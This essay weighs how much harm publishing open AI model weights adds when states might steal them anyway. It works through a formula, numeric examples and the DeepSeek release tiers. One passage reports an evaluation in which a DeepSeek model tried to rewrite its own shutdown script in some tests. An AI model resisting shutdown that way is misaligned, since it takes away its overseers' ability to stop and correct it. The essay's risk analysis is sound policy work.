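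Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about software flaws is now out of date. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for flaws. By 2026 an open model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes into working attacks. Kapoor and colleagues had allowed for this by listing the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

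The US government adopted the same approach later in 2024. In July, the Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open models that a presidential order had required. The report weighed the marginal risks and benefits of open weights, found too little evidence to justify restricting them, and recommended that the government monitor the risks so that it could act later. By January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness.

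Despite agreement on the test, there are still few measurements. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) found that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

The possibility of theft matters when choosing what to compare an openly released model with. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as with the present, and discuss one in which the developer keeps the model closed and sells access to it. They warn against assuming that such a model is automatically safe, because users sometimes get around its safeguards. A thief could get around all of them at once, so a published model should be compared with a closed model that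 somebody may steal.

### Calculating what release adds

The calculation starts by dividing possible users into classes, such as states, criminals and individuals. For each class i, Hᵢ is the expected harm its members would do with the weights, beyond what they would do with the tools they already have, and pᵢ is the chance that they would get the weights if the developer didn't publish them.

If the developer publishes, class i has the weights for certain and the expected harm is Hᵢ. If it doesn't, the expected harm is pᵢHᵢ. The difference is Hᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so

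marginal contribution of release = Σ Hᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the classes.

In this invented example, publishing the weights causes 100 points of harm in total. A leading state has a 60% chance of stealing them, while criminals and individuals have almost no chance.

| Class | H | p | Expected harm if the weights stay closed | Harm that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
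| Leading state | 20 | 0.60 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Criminals | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Individuals | 30 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 29.4 |
| Total | 100 | | 15.1 | 84.9 |

A 60% chance of state theft reduces what open release adds by only 12 points. Even if the state were certain to steal the weights, release would still add 76.9 points, almost all from people who could not realistically have stolen them.

The result changes if the thief might publish the weights. If the chance of publication is 50%, criminals and individuals have a 30% chance of getting them (0.6 × 0.5), and the total falls to 64. It falls to about 62 if we include the small chances they already had of getting the weights some other way. A 50% chance is too high for a state that wants to keep its theft secret, but more realistic for an extortion group or an activist.

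A developer also has to weigh the harm against the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method provides no way to do this, so it can't determine whether a model should be released. In the example, publishing is worthwhile if its benefits are worth more than 84.9 points. If there were no chance of theft, the benefits would have to exceed 100 points. The possibility of theft therefore changes the decision only if the benefits are worth between 84.9 and 100 points.

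Zuckerberg's argument is stronger on the benefits. A secret theft gives universities and start-ups nothing, so the chance of theft doesn't reduce what they would gain from an open release. Hugging Face benefited from an open model in July 2026, when it used one to analyse the break-in after commercial models had refused.

But a developer can provide some of these benefits without publishing the weights. Zvi mentions Neil Chowdhury's suggestion to give outside researchers full access to a model's internals without putting its weights online, and acknowledges that the weights could still get out this way. In the example, if such a programme raised every class's chance of obtaining the weights by five percentage points, it would add five points of expected harm, compared with 84.9 for publishing.

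### Four ways to get the wrong p

This formula uses the probability that a particular class of user will get a particular model, but most published estimates are of something else. Four mistakes are especially easy to make.

For a developer deciding whether to publish its model, the relevant probability is the chance that its own weights will be stolen, which can be much lower than the chance that at least one developer's will. Suppose five companies face the same independent risk of state theft, and there is a 60% chance that a state steals from at least one of them. The chance for any one company is then only about 17%. If one of the five is deciding whether to publish, the possibility of state theft removes about three points from the total, whereas using the 60% figure would remove 12.

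The industry-wide figure is more accurate when the five models are nearly interchangeable, because a state that has stolen one gains little when another company publishes an equally good one. But if the company considering release is clearly ahead of its competitors, a model stolen from one of them is a poor substitute for the one it would release.

Treating a forecast of announcements as a forecast of theft causes the opposite problem and makes release look more harmful than it is. If the chance of theft is 60% but the chance of an announcement is only 15%, using the 15% subtracts three points from the estimated harm of release instead of 12.

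Timing can matter even more. If the risk is constant, a 60% chance of theft over four years means only about a 12% chance over 200 days, which is roughly how long a frontier model kept its lead over open models in hacking in 2026. A theft two years after release doesn't matter if criminals and states can download a better model by then, whereas publishing the weights gives them the model from the first day.

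Timing can also strengthen the argument for release. A state with lasting access to a company's network might take each model during training, months before the company decides whether to publish. For that state, p would already be close to 1 by then. The relevant probability is therefore that the state has the weights at release or gets them soon afterwards, while the model is still ahead.

The most serious mistake is to treat theft by one state as access for everyone. Giving all three classes in the example a p of 0.6 would make release appear to add only 40 points, less than half of the correct total. People make this mistake whenever they go from "China will get it anyway" to "it will be out there anyway". Tse and colleagues point out that an open release can't admit some users and exclude others. They also explain that users with few resources wouldn't have to remove a published model's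 safeguards themselves, because a skilled team could do it and put the modified version online for anyone to download.

The reduction also depends on which states are likely to steal the model. If China accounted for 10 of the 20 points for states and had a 60% chance of stealing the model, and other states accounted for the remaining 10 and had a combined 20% chance, the possibility of state theft would remove eight points instead of 12.

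### When somebody else will publish a similar model

A user doesn't need the same weights if another developer publishes a model that is just as good. This possibility often matters more than theft, because it raises p for every class.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that another company will publish a comparable model on the same day. Release then adds only a fifth as much harm as before, or 17 points, whereas it would still add 76.9 points if theft by the leading state were certain. The likelihood that someone else will publish a similar model is therefore potentially a much better argument for open release than the likelihood that someone will steal this one.

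It is weaker if the similar model comes later. If the harm would be spread evenly over a year and the similar model would appear after four months, release adds about 40 points, not 17. Most of those 40 points come from the four months in which nobody could have downloaded anything comparable.

Measurements of the gap between open and closed models help estimate this delay. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI found an average of four months for 2026. These are averages across many tasks, and a model can be ordinary at one dangerous task and far ahead at another.

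When OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the release probably added little to the help already available for making biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical knowledge that somebody making such a weapon might need. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed one, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which anyone could already download, performed about as well. For hacking, however, British and American testers found a year after that release that a leading open model was well behind the newest closed models. Publishing one of those closed models would have given attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere for free.

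Existing open models and future ones affect different terms in the formula. A model that people can already download reduces H, because it is one of the tools they have. A model that another company may publish later raises p. Anyone who counts the same model in both terms will underestimate what release adds.

When several developers reason this way at once, they can produce an outcome that all of them would have liked to prevent, even if each calculates correctly. Suppose three companies hold equally dangerous models, and each correctly believes that there is a 90% chance that at least one of the others will publish. Each calculates that its own release would add only 8.5 points of harm, but if all three held back, they would avoid 84.9 points. Kapoor and colleagues recognised that release decisions could require coordination, which their method can't supply.

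Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable. If each new open model raises the risk by 5% over the one before, ten of them raise it by 63%.

### If one state would do most of the harm

A supporter of the theft argument can fairly object that the example assigns only 20 of the 100 points to the leading state. If the worst outcome is that China uses a stolen model to overtake the US in AI research or to break into critical systems, perhaps the leading state should get 80.

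Suppose it does, with 12 points for criminals and eight for individuals. At a 60% chance of theft, release now adds

80 × 0.4 + 12 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.98 = 51.2

The possibility of state theft removes 48 points instead of 12. The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions, with the remaining harm split between criminals and individuals in roughly the same proportion as before.

| Leading state's share of the harm | State's p = 0.3 | State's p = 0.6 | State's p = 0.9 |
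|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90.9 | 84.9 | 78.9 |
| 50 points | 83.1 | 68.1 | 53.1 |
| 80 points | 75.2 | 51.2 | 27.2 |

A high probability of theft substantially reduces the harm added by open release only if the state that would steal the weights also accounts for much of that harm. Anyone who cites theft as a reason for open release therefore has to argue both that theft is likely and that this state would cause much of the harm.

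There are good reasons to give states a large share. Tse and colleagues expect the risks from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced users, because running and modifying such models takes expertise and a lot of computing power. A state can also use a model across its army, spy agencies and research laboratories.

But people don't have to own the chips. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosting companies run open models for their customers, so a criminal could rent access to a published model. The hosts know which models they are running and could watch for abuse, but a criminal could look for a host that doesn't. A leading state also already has more skilled hackers and better tools, so the same model may add less to what it can do. And it has more to lose from retaliation than a ransomware gang does. These are reasons to give states a smaller share, at least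 for crimes and attacks that don't require large numbers of staff.

The theft argument has one more point in its favour. A state that is the only holder of a dangerous model may do more harm than it could if everyone had it, because defenders wouldn't have the same tool for finding and fixing flaws. The formula then needs two values for the state, one for each situation:

harm added for that state = H(if everyone has the weights) − p × H(if only the thief has them)

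Suppose the state would do 80 points of harm if the weights were public, but 100 if it had stolen them secretly. If the probability of theft is 0.6, release raises the expected harm from the state by 20 points and total expected harm by 39.2. If the probability is 0.9, release lowers the expected harm from the state by 10 points and raises the total by only 9.2, so on these assumptions Zuckerberg's argument almost works.

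The case for open release still depends on whether there is a better way to help defenders. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos without publishing it. If such a programme reaches the people who maintain important software, it can provide much of the protection of an open release without giving the model to criminals. But it reaches fewer defenders, and a private company chooses them.

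The developer can also change p. With the same figures, keeping the weights closed leads to 60.8 points of expected harm if the state has a 60% chance of stealing them, and 20.8 if better security reduces that chance to 20%. Publishing leads to 100 points in either case. So people who think theft by one state would be disastrous have a better reason to spend money on security than to publish the model, unless they believe security can't make much difference.

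Uncertainty about the figures is another reason to wait, because a developer can't withdraw a model it has already published. If it isn't sure whether the state's share is 20 points or 80, or whether p is 0.3 or 0.9, it can keep the weights closed while it finds out, and still publish them later. The drawback is that researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime.

### What current release policies take into account

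On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company said it would continue to publish weights, but its most capable models would first have to pass stricter checks. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that is average overall may still lead in one of these areas.

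| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Its standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without outside safeguards, and approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval from its ethics committee |

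A red-line analysis checks how close the model comes to outcomes that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The tests without safeguards matter because downloaded weights don't include the filters on DeepSeek's servers. In an evaluation published in November by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off. The 40% figure is more relevant for estimating H, whether the model is published or stolen.

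This policy is based on marginal risk. L1 models are the easiest to publish because anyone who wants their abilities can already download a stronger model. L3 models are the hardest because the only comparable models are behind other companies' controls. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng [程], 2026), DeepSeek also records severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution for each risk it estimates.

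Theft doesn't appear in the reported criteria for the tiers. Cheng mentions it only as something DeepSeek's own cybersecurity is supposed to prevent, along with unauthorised access to model weights or their release. None of the reported rules makes it easier to publish a model because a state may already have stolen it or a similar one. In the formula's terms, DeepSeek considers what other companies have published but sets the chance of theft at zero.

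Leaving theft out of the rule is a reasonable simplification if the leading state accounts for 20% of the harm, since it changes the total by only 12 points. It would be a large omission at 80%, though an American developer worried about China would have more reason to correct it than a Chinese one. Theft is also hard to include because a developer like DeepSeek, which can test the strongest open model, has no such way to check whether a spy agency has a secret copy of a closed one.

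A moving comparison has the weakness that Tse and colleagues described. If another company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next one may drop from L2 to L1 without being any less dangerous. Recording the cumulative contribution could help DeepSeek notice this, but news reports of the policy don't explain how the record would affect a decision.

It isn't clear whether the policy is in force. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). Guancha's article gave no reason for the removal and relied on copies that other people had saved.

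Tse and colleagues, who work for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommend a similar approach. They would require the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and lighter checks for those well below it. They also think developers should treat an ability as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one, because they can't filter an open model's users or monitor what they do. That comparison assumes that a closed model's controls hold. If a state obtained a stolen copy, the comparison would be weaker for that state, but the controls would still apply to everyone else.

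Some developers are trying to reduce H instead. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced measures to make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If partners use such a head start to fix the flaws a model can find, attackers will gain less from the model, whether they download the weights or steal them.
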